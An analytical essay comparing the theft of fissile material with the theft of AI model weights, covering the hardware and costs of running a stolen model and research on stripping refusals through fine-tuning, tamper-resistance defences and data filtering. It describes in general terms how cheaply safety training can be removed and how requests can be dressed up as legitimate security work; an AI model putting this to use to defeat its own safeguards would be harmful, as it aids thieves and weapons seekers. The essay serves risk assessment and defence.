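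The remaining work is still demanding. The thieves must move the material to a safe place, perhaps with police and soldiers in pursuit. They must set up a well-equipped machine shop and assemble a team of scientists, technicians, machinists and competent managers. Some of these people will have families, colleagues and former employers who notice that they have gone. Mueller thinks the work could take months, or a year or more, and the group would have to keep it secret throughout. It would then have to smuggle the very heavy bomb to other trusted, technically skilled people in the target country, and the bomb might still not work.

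Mueller also cites Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, senior physicists at the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, who thought a group without state support could hardly build a bomb. They said that rough sketches would not be enough and that even a group with a good blueprint would have to redesign the weapon. Mueller also cites Stephen Younger, who had run nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos. Younger called it "far-fetched at best" that a terrorist group could make a bomb while working in isolation with unreliable electricity and few tools.

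Younger's remark applies best to a group hiding in the mountains, and much less to one with money and a rented workshop in an industrial city. Bunn and Wier note that South Africa assembled its nuclear weapons in a building that looked like an ordinary warehouse. They also think the team could be small, possibly no larger than a single terrorist cell. If they are right, several of Mueller's obstacles would be smaller, because a small team in an ordinary building has fewer people to recruit, less to pay for and less to hide.

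A group with good leaders, plenty of money and skilled recruits would have better odds at every step, so twenty obstacles would not make success as unlikely as twenty separate gambles would. A group that had already stolen enough material would probably be better organised than most. Bunn and Wier similarly suggest that many of the few groups able to get the material and build the simpler type of bomb could also learn to build the harder one. But a group might get its material through a lucky contact with a guard, and skill at bribery would not help it to machine uranium.

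Mueller is probably right that most terrorist organisations would fail even if someone gave them the material, but Bunn and Wier are probably right that an exceptional one might succeed. A group that began preparing only after the theft would need perhaps a year. That would give the authorities a chance to find the material, but only if they knew it was missing. Bunn and his co-authors describe recovering it as a major challenge, since it is small and hard to detect. A group that had recruited its team and prepared the other parts in advance would leave the authorities much less time.

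### Groups that tried

Only two terrorist groups are widely thought to have made a sustained effort to get nuclear weapons. One was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that pursued them in the early 1990s. The cult had a lot of money and some scientifically trained members, and it looked for uranium in Australia and weapons in Russia. It turned instead to chemical weapons, and in March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

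Aum's sarin programme gives some indication of how the cult might have fared at building a bomb. Mueller reports an estimate that it spent $30 million on the programme, several times what Zimmerman and Lewis thought a nuclear device would cost, barring surprises in the price of uranium. Aum still produced impure sarin for the subway attack and released it by puncturing plastic bags with umbrellas, so money and qualifications evidently didn't guarantee good work. Yet the police failed to stop the cult, which completed a difficult technical project and killed people with it.

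Al-Qaeda is the more disputed case. Bunn and his co-authors say it sought nuclear weapons for almost two decades, repeatedly tried to buy stolen material or weapons, and tried to recruit experts. It reportedly also tested conventional explosives for its nuclear programme in the Afghan desert. Mueller considers the evidence thin. The 9/11 Commission reported that Osama bin Laden's aides had tried to buy uranium in Sudan around 1993 and that the sellers had cheated them, but two people in a position to know told the journalist Lawrence Wright that this never happened. A computer recovered from al-Qaeda held a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on all weapons of mass destruction, apparently with nothing for nuclear work.

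American intelligence agencies found no credible information that al-Qaeda had obtained fissile material or a nuclear weapon, but they judged that the group could have built at least a crude device if it had obtained the material. Bunn and Wier found that its nuclear work showed only modest sophistication. These judgements are compatible if the agencies meant what the group could eventually have done with recruits and time, rather than what its members could do in 2001.

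As far as anyone knows, neither group had enough fissile material for a bomb, so neither reached the stage where weaponization would have become the main problem. Their failures are therefore evidence about how hard the material is to get.

Few thefts of material that could go into a bomb have been confirmed. Bunn and Wier counted 18 seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium that the countries concerned had confirmed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. By 2011, Bunn and his co-authors counted 20 cases of theft or loss and said others were known to have occurred. The IAEA's trafficking database had more than 4,000 entries by the end of 2023, but it covers all radioactive material, and most entries describe things such as lost or abandoned industrial sources. Only about 350 were connected, or probably connected, with trafficking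 or malicious use, and few of those involved material that could go into a bomb.

According to Mueller, all the known thefts of highly enriched uranium combined fall far short of what a crude bomb would need. None of the thieves had a connection to al-Qaeda or a buyer waiting, and most got caught while looking for a buyer. These cases are reassuring only about thieves who get caught, because a careful thief with a buyer already arranged would be the least likely to appear in the records. Bunn and Wier ask how many thefts nobody has detected.

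No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb, and sceptics reasonably count this in their favour. *Fear and Nuclear Terrorism*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, calls the fear of nuclear terrorism "unjustified by available data". The record is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. In an essay published by NDU Press (2018), the political scientist Graham Allison used the investor Warren Buffett's reasoning to show that a 10 per cent chance of an attack each year would make one almost certain within 50 years. At that rate, the world would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of getting through the 25 years after September 2001 without an attack.

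But the record cannot show which barrier prevented an attack. Suppose that one in a hundred groups that try can get the material, and that half of those can turn it into a bomb. One attempt in 200 would succeed. The success rate would be the same if half of the groups could get the material but only one in a hundred of those could build the bomb. Decades without an attack would be equally likely in both cases, but stolen material would be far more dangerous in the first. There may also have been very few serious attempts, in which case neither barrier has been tested much.

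This distinction matters for stolen model weights. If scarce material explains most of the nuclear record, that record shows what can happen when governments make theft hard. It does not show that the difficulty of building a bomb from stolen material has kept anyone safe.

### A state that has prepared in advance

For a state with a weapons programme, the steps after getting the material can be very quick. The IAEA estimates "conversion time", which is how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It is days for material that is already metal, weeks for most other forms of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and one to three months for material still inside used reactor fuel. The agency uses these estimates to decide how often to inspect, so that inspectors can arrive before the parts are finished.

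Conversion times leave out moving the material to the workshop and assembling the weapon, so they understate how long it takes to build a bomb. They also assume a government has planned the whole operation, with facilities ready and people trained. A terrorist group starting with only the material would have to do much of that preparation first, which is why estimates for such a group are in months rather than days.

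Iraq's attempt to build a bomb shows how much the preparation matters. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a secret crash programme to take highly enriched uranium from the fuel of its research reactors and make a single bomb by about April 1991. The uranium was already in the country, under IAEA inspection, and Iraq had hundreds of specialists who had worked on weapons for years, but it had not finished preparing the bomb. Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991, and Iraq probably would not have met the deadline anyway.

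This makes Kamp's example a little stronger than Bunn and Wier allow. For a few months, Iraq's problem was no longer only how to produce the material, and a government with far more resources than any terrorist group still needed more time than it had. But Kamp's larger conclusion still doesn't follow, because the programme ran for less than half a year before the war ended it.

A country that had finished such preparations would face almost no further barrier once it had stolen or diverted enough material, and might finish a bomb within weeks. In this respect it would be much like a country that stole model weights and already had the data centres to run them. The nuclear barrier is serious mainly for groups with no such programme, whose recruits, money and hiding places are also the hardest to predict.

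### Whether AI makes the work easier

If AI could do part of a bomb-maker's work, building a bomb from stolen fissile material would be easier than the older studies suggest. Published assessments pay less attention to this possibility than to biological and chemical weapons. The National Academies warned in 2024 that the information age was making it easier for terrorists to obtain sensitive nuclear information, but they discussed AI chiefly as a source of misinformation. They worried that false messages after an attack might lead people to ignore life-saving instructions.

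In January 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It added that its testers had not used classified information, which limited their ability to assess some steps. That April, OpenAI's revised safety framework listed nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research, while biological and chemical risks were among the main categories it tracked more closely. Models have improved greatly since then, so the o3-mini finding is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

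Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to build a filter for conversations about nuclear technology. The filter, announced in August 2025, distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests. A government agency with access to secret information therefore thought some conversations worth blocking, but the filter isn't evidence of how much a model could help someone who had them. Like other filters of this kind, it would not restrict a thief running a stolen copy of the model.

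The older evidence suggests where AI would help least. A model cannot supply fissile material. If the Nth Country physicists could find most of what they needed in a library in the 1960s, a model that only explained the same publications more clearly would save time without removing the main difficulty. A model also cannot practise a machinist's skills for them, although it might help a moderately skilled machinist recognise and correct mistakes.

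AI might have its largest effect on the size of the team. Mueller's case depends heavily on how many specialists a group must recruit and on the risk that one of them will talk. An AI system that could do the work of several specialists would let a smaller group attempt the project, with fewer people to pay and fewer who might go to the police. Stolen fissile material would then be somewhat more like stolen weights, which a few people could use without much outside help.

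## From stolen weights to a running model

A thief with stolen weights needs chips with enough memory to hold the model, software that matches its architecture, electricity, and someone who can operate the computers, rather than the machine shop and team of specialists needed to build a bomb. To get more than written answers, the thief also needs tools the model can use to act. The cost depends mainly on how much work the thief wants the model to do.

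### Fitting the model into memory

Developers rarely disclose the size of their closed models, so a large open-weight model has to stand in for a stolen one. One of the best documented is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It is close to the leading closed models in ability. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it scored 67.5, compared with 70 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Moonshot's results in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*.

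The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is the usual technical name for its weights. Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

The real files are somewhat larger, because parts of the model need more precise numbers and the four-bit format needs extra scaling factors. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured them at 1,561 gigabytes. They would fit on one ordinary hard drive and take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

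Running the model from a hard drive would be far too slow, because the chips have to read billions of weights to produce each token. Most of K3's weights belong to 896 blocks called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for each token, which leaves 104 billion weights active at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be kept in fast memory.

An H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Twenty H100s could barely hold the weights, leaving almost no room for the model's working memory, which grows with the length of the text it handles. Hyperstack used 32, which at its own price of $2 per chip per hour comes to $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. The $5.5 million that Zimmerman and Lewis allowed for a bomb would rent these chips for almost ten years.

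Newer chips make the set-up smaller. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them in one machine are enough. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from a project that makes free software for running models, describes eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips as the easiest ways to run K3.

A stolen closed model might be much larger. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage thought that GPT-4.5, released by OpenAI in early 2025, probably had many trillions of parameters, based on public speculation about its predecessor. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need about seven times as much memory as K3, or roughly 230 H100s. At Hyperstack's price, these would cost $460 an hour, or $11,000 a day. A successful criminal gang could afford that for much longer than a lone extremist.

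A thief willing to wait could run K3 without AI chips. Some ordinary servers can hold 1.6 terabytes in their main memory, though it is slower than an AI chip's memory. The server has to read a little over 50 gigabytes of weights for each token, so one that reads 500 gigabytes a second could produce at most about ten tokens a second, and probably fewer. That is too slow for long projects but fast enough to answer a few questions.

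### The bill for training and the bill for running

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has published enough about its DeepSeek-V4-Pro model for outsiders to estimate how much computation the main training run took. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, so the run needed almost 10²⁵ calculations.

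The research organisation Epoch AI converts such a figure into a cost by dividing it by the number of calculations a chip completes in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion calculations a second, but training uses only part of that. If it uses 30 per cent, DeepSeek's run took about 9 million chip-hours, which would cost $18 million at Hyperstack's price. Kimi K3 has about twice as many active parameters, so training it on the same amount of text would take about 19 million chip-hours and cost $39 million. The same money would pay for 32 chips to run one copy of K3 for nearly 70 years.

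Even this understates what the thief avoids, because it leaves out the later stages of training, the failed experiments and the salaries. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI models, gives DeepSeek as an example. The company put the final training run of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, at $5.6 million, while analysts thought it had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

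The computing needed to train a model and to run it can be compared in chips, without assumptions about prices. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*. Eight of the same chips can run it, according to NVIDIA's deployment guide, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. A thief would therefore need less than one chip for every 300 that Mistral used.

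### Software, power and people

Weights are useless without a program that carries out the right calculations in the right order. Anyone with suitable chips could start Kimi K3 with a single command on the day Moonshot published the weights, because vLLM's engineers had prepared the software in advance. They had to adapt vLLM's method of reusing earlier calculations because K3 processes long texts in an unusual way. Runpod, another company that rents out chips, warned its customers that the normal way of installing vLLM would not work for K3 and that they needed a special package. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to a rival program, gives different settings for different types of chip.

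Someone who steals a closed model has no such guide. If the thief did not also take the developer's code, an engineer would have to work out the architecture and write or adapt software for it. The names and dimensions of the tables that hold the weights reveal a good deal about the architecture. Brundage points out that models from different companies are broadly similar in many ways, so the engineer could probably start from free software such as vLLM. The work might take days if the architecture is conventional. An unusual one could take a skilled team weeks or longer, and small mistakes might make the model perform worse without stopping it from running.

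Some developers also run their models on chips that are hard for outsiders to buy, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Software written for either will not work on an NVIDIA chip, but the weights are only numbers, and an engineer can convert them for other hardware, though the model will usually run more slowly. Hyperstack faced a mild mismatch of this kind with K3. H100s lack circuits for four-bit arithmetic, and neither vLLM's recipe nor its launch guide listed them as suitable for K3, but Hyperstack got the model running on them by using more chips.

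Electricity is a small problem for one copy. Four servers with eight H100s each draw up to about 40 kilowatts, roughly what thirty American homes use on average, and anyone who rents the chips doesn't have to supply the power. One copy also doesn't need many operators. Runpod writes its instructions for customers who can set up a rented machine by following a list of steps. An engineer who has run large open-weight models before could probably run a stolen one alone once the software worked.

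A model also needs tools to do more than write answers. Developers supply these through a program called a harness, which lets the model run commands, search the web and keep track of a long task. Brundage describes the weights as the centre of an AI system that also includes its interface, its tools and methods for getting better answers by running the model for longer.

Moonshot's results for K3 suggest that tools matter a lot but that a thief could easily replace them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and 56 with general-purpose ones. On DeepSWE, it scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple one that anyone can download. On one of Moonshot's own coding tests, it did slightly better with an Anthropic harness than with Moonshot's. These are one company's figures for one model, and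 a developer might train a closed model to depend more heavily on private tools.

### What happened after the LLaMA leak

Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023, shows how quickly outsiders can get a model running. Meta announced it on 24 February, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released free software that could run the smallest version on an Apple laptop. Within days another enthusiast had it running, extremely slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had spent less than $600 fine-tuning to follow instructions.

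Much of this speed came from LLaMA's small size. The smallest version had 7 billion parameters, which take up about 4 gigabytes at four bits each. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters. Gerganov's software shrank LLaMA's original files by storing each number less precisely. Moonshot already stores most of K3 at four bits per parameter, so a thief could shrink it much less before its answers got worse.

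Meta had also published the program for running LLaMA and a paper describing the model's architecture. The people who improved on Meta's program worked in public, where anybody could test a change or fix a mistake. A thief who wants to keep the theft of a closed model secret can't ask thousands of strangers for help. If the thief publishes the weights, strangers can help, and the history of LLaMA suggests that they would solve the software problems fast. Most of them would then need to rent or share machines, since K3 is far too large for a laptop.

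### When most of the cost lies ahead of the thief

One copy on a few machines can serve only a limited number of people. Runpod recommends a single machine with eight B300 chips for testing and light use within an organisation. According to Northflank, a company that helps customers run software in the cloud, Moonshot advises using 64 or more chips to offer K3 as a public service. Even Moonshot, the model's owner, had to stop accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough computing power, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

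Ord examines this part of the problem by supposing that training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, and that developers instead improve their models by having them do a hundred times more computation on each task. Someone who stole the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. That saving falls to about a quarter of its value each year as chips and algorithms improve, so $40 million today would become $10 million in a year and $2.5 million in two. The thief would also have to pay for the hundredfold increase in running costs. Ord concludes that running the model on anything like the scale of a leading AI company would cost the thief much more than training it did.

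He supports this with a simple formula for the computation a model uses over its lifetime:

total ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, d is the number of questions people ask and I is the number of tokens in each answer. Post-training covers the later stages of training. For a model like GPT-4, Ord suggests a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. With these figures, running the model uses more compute than the first stage of training after ten billion answers. If each answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, this happens after 100 million answers. Ord leaves out the constants, which would roughly triple both numbers. Even then, a popular chatbot could produce that many answers within days.

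By 2026 the first half of his supposition looked doubtful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. As genaiassembling notes, most open-weight models stayed near a trillion parameters for about two years while their developers concentrated on longer reasoning. But K3 is nearly three times that size, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about three times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3, which came out sixteen months earlier. A thief who steals the newest model therefore still avoids a large and growing training cost.

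The second half has held up better, since models now do much more work on each task. K3 reasons at length before every answer and defaults to maximum effort. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model can match its larger one on reasoning tests when it reasons for longer, which supports Ord's claim that computation at the time of use can make up for a smaller training run. But developers have also reduced the computation needed for each token. On a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that the previous version needed, and a tenth of the working memory.

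Prices have not risen for every model since RAND's estimate of less than $5 per million tokens. For a million tokens of output, The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists $3.48 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mistral charges $2.10 for its newest large model, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). These prices include whatever profit or loss the companies make, so they are only a rough guide to cost.

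Ord also describes a future in which developers use the extra computation during training. A model might spend a long time on each of a million problems, and the developer would then train a new model to reach the same answers directly. The new model's weights would contain the improvement, so a thief would get it without having to repeat the computation. DeepSeek does something related when it trains separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then combines their skills in a single model. The more developers rely on such methods, the less Ord's first argument applies.

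### A few valuable tasks

A thief who wants only a few things from the model does not need to run it on a company's scale. Ord accepts this in an appendix, where he notes that a model answering a single question could produce trillions of tokens before the total computation rose noticeably above that used in training. But ten trillion tokens at DeepSeek's price would cost about $35 million, a large sum for a criminal gang.

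Suppose a group wants the model to complete a smaller project of 1,000 tasks that take a million tokens each. Assume that its 32 rented H100s can work on 30 tasks at a time, producing 30 tokens a second on each, though an expert operator might do much better. The project would take 13 days and cost about $20,000. If each task needed a hundred times as many tokens, the project would cost $2 million and take one copy of the model three and a half years, although the group could finish sooner at the same cost by renting more chips.

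So Ord's argument applies to small projects, but how much it matters depends on the thief's budget. The hundredfold increase would put this project beyond the means of a lone extremist and most terrorist cells, but a state could easily afford it. The increase would also do less to stop someone who needed the model's help with only a few tasks, since ten tasks would still cost just $20,000.

### What a state short of chips could run

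A government that could not buy many AI chips could still run a stolen model on a useful scale. Suppose it had 3,000 H200s, the number Mistral used to train Mistral Large 3. They might cost around $100 million, which many governments could afford if they could find a seller. NVIDIA's guide *Kimi K3* includes a set-up for running that model on 32 H200s, so the government could run 93 copies of a model like K3. At 30 tasks per copy, it could run about 2,800 tasks at once, day and night. The project that would take a small group 13 days would take the government a few hours, or two weeks if every task needed a hundred times as many tokens.

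That would be enough for a large hacking campaign or to assist a weapons laboratory, but not to compete with the model's owner. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a developer could run millions of copies of a model at once on the chips used to train it, counting each task as a copy. If each task needed a hundred times as much computation, the developer's millions would fall to tens of thousands, and the government's 2,800 would fall to 28.

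The chip shortage would hurt most if the government wanted to use the model for AI research, as in Banerjee's example of a lagging country. Researchers have to test new ideas by training models, which takes the same chips needed to run the stolen model. A country with few chips would have to choose between more automated researchers and more experiments for them to run.

### What the weights do not teach

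Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run and fine-tune the model without doing any research. They contrast this with stealing what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and practical knowledge used to build a model. A country with enough chips, data and engineers can use a stolen insight to improve every model it builds afterwards.

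"Immediate" is a slight exaggeration by their own account, because their list of insights includes methods of making a model run faster and cheaper, as well as harnesses and techniques for getting better answers. If these are secret, a thief with only the weights will run the model less efficiently than its owner does. Ord also points out that many ways of using more computation on a problem stop helping after a while, and finding ones that keep working takes skilled researchers. A thief could therefore rent a hundred times as many chips and get much less benefit from them than the developer would.

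The larger gap for a thief is the experience needed to build the next model. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, found that a known method of carrying more information between the layers of a network often made training unstable when they stacked many layers. They solved the problem by restricting the numbers that control the flow of information. A thief could probably find this restriction by studying the model, but would not find a record of the unstable runs that led to it or the recipe for the training data.

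Without that knowledge, the thief falls behind quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone make a given amount of computation about three times as effective each year. With the fivefold annual growth in computation, the effective computation behind the best models grows about fifteenfold a year. A country that steals one model and learns nothing else would need to steal another before long to keep up. However, Banerjee suspects that an attacker capable of taking the weights has probably taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets as well.

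## Whether a stolen model's safeguards hold

A stolen model may refuse to help the thief who runs it. How long it keeps refusing depends on where the developer put the safeguards.

A stolen model runs without the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring, but it keeps its trained refusals. It also keeps any gaps in its knowledge that the developer created by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

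Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Any of these safeguards that were filters or monitoring would do nothing after a theft. Losing them would also weaken the model's refusals, because people can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request. A company that notices this can close the account, but a thief can reword requests indefinitely.

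### What it takes to remove refusals

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a dangerous request much more than it changes what the model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains that training a finished model rarely alters its stored knowledge deeply enough to keep later fine-tuning from restoring it.

Removing a model's refusals has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for setting access to AI models according to their risks, cites an old result in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. A model the size of Kimi K3 would cost more, since fine-tuning usually takes more memory than running a model. But even a hundred times that would be $20,000, less than half of what Hyperstack would charge to run K3 for a month.

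*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, modified 21 open-weight models to weaken their safeguards. It scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It excluded modified versions that lost more than a tenth of their score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model still had a modified version that scored above 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. In a preliminary test, a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. A convincing answer may still be wrong, so the scores are better evidence that refusals fail than that the modified models are dangerous.

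Modification can also damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, one model's score on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A thief who ruins a copy of the weights can start again from the original file, but a bomb-maker who spoils stolen uranium has no copy to go back to.

### Training a model to resist modification

Researchers have tried to make refusals survive further training. One approach, called PATCHER, comes from a team mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing and appears in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). The developer simulates hostile fine-tuning on a copy of the model and records how the weights change. It then trains the original to give safe answers both with and without that change, by minimising

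α × loss(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × loss(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the change the simulated attack produced. The loss measures how far the model is from giving the desired safe answers, and α sets how much the attacked version counts. The team set α at 0.5, so the attacked and original versions counted equally. The team repeated the cycle 15 times, and the whole process took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

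In one test, the protected model gave harmful answers to 18 per cent of requests after hostile fine-tuning, compared with 56 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training. But the attackers in that test used the same kind of data as the developer's simulation. When they used an unfamiliar dataset, the figures were 71 and 76 per cent, so most of the benefit disappeared. The protection kept more of its benefit on another unfamiliar dataset, where the figures were 37 and 70 per cent. It also weakened as the attackers used more examples. A thief can choose both the data and how much of it to use. The team ran most of its tests on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

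Earlier defences have done badly when other people tested them. In the Tsinghua team's own comparison, three of them left the model no safer than ordinary training did. Hossain and colleagues tried seven on three models, and none withstood full-strength tampering. They also tested some protected models that other researchers had released. One of these had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the unprotected version, but few customers would want it because it scored only 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 without the defence.

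Some defences worked against a deliberately weakened attack, and one cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model under its supervision, but they are little use against a thief, whose attack nobody limits. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found defence papers often claim resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers have found that the best defences last several hundred steps. PATCHER's results therefore need independent testing before anyone relies on them.

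### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed the 8 to 9 per cent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In a less strict version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

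The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models with the best defences added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Still, O'Brien and colleagues say this amount of fine-tuning is not large in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to do that could probably continue for longer.

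The researchers think the thief's main difficulty might be finding good material to train on. The biological texts they used were fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous information, and came from a larger research project whose collections and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering gives a model a little of the protection that fissile material has, because the thief would still need scarce training material that did not come with the weights. But people can copy documents as easily as weights, so a single good collection would serve every thief who obtained it.

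The protection also failed when the researchers gave the filtered models the missing information. The models could answer questions about a scientific abstract in the prompt, although they had not learned its contents in training. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, reduced this problem. No defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

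O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model. This is fair for simple facts, but a model might still help someone apply a paper they couldn't understand on their own. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because the researchers wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract.

Other work suggests that filtering could become more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. The largest model filtered this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent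 figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones.

The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, and a thief could restore that knowledge with less training than the factor suggests. Rathi and Radford report that their method was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading technique for removing knowledge from a finished model, but that technique is a weak defence.

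A filter may also miss dangerous documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) addressed this by steering dangerous knowledge into a small part of the network during training, then setting that part's weights to zero. This also removed some of the knowledge from documents the filter had missed. They tried to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million for a model made to forget after training and 92 million for a model trained on strictly filtered data. Ninety-two million tokens is roughly 70 million words. That much text is easy to find on ordinary biology, but probably much harder to find on secret weapons work.

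All these methods depend on the developer being willing to do without the knowledge. Rathi and Radford say most frontier developers do some basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that developers did not say precisely what they removed or how well it worked. A company that sells its model to biologists has a reason to leave more in. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only when working for trusted users. A thief would then have to steal the database as well to get that knowledge.

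Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge found in a small share of documents, and they found it much less useful against general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking may also be hard to filter out, because much of the skill is ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

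Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could train the model much further but could not build one like it from scratch.

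Their training reduced refusals to nearly zero while keeping the model's scores on general tests. In biology the modified model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own biology tests it beat the company's closed o3 model only once, by one point. The two did about equally well, however, in tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation.

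OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach that level in biology or cybersecurity either. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but it also used training methods that few attackers could match. Wallace and colleagues admit that larger training sets or better tools might have produced a more capable version.

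The result is much less reassuring about a stolen frontier model. In July 2025, less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. Anyone who stole that model would have started at a level that OpenAI's engineers could not reach with gpt-oss, and would have needed only to remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued.

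Their test also suggests that merely reducing the dangerous material in training data gives a developer little protection. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological material in gpt-oss's training data, with no clear effect on its biology scores compared with a similar model trained on the full amount. This is compatible with the O'Brien team's result, because that team removed nearly everything on its chosen subject.

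### Requests that models do not refuse

The original gpt-oss never refused any of Wallace and colleagues' hacking exercises, so they had no cybersecurity refusals to remove. The closed o3 refused only 0.7 per cent of the time. Companies hire people to break into their systems to find weaknesses, so a model that refused all such work would be useless to many honest customers. A thief can present an attack to a stolen model as the same kind of job, and nobody will check who owns the target.

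The same problem arises in biology. Of OpenAI's four main sets of biology questions, only one drew many refusals, because most of the others asked about ordinary laboratory work. Someone who asked only such questions could get a lot of help without fine-tuning the model. Some models also refuse less than others. One Mistral model that Hossain and colleagues tested scored 0.64 for harmfulness before they modified it.

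### The delay for each kind of thief

Nobody has published a study of how long real thieves take to remove safeguards, so any estimate involves guesswork. A state with AI engineers and data centres would probably need a few days at most to remove a model's refusals. Adding knowledge the model lacks might take weeks or months if the state had to collect the information, but a government with its own weapons scientists may already have it.

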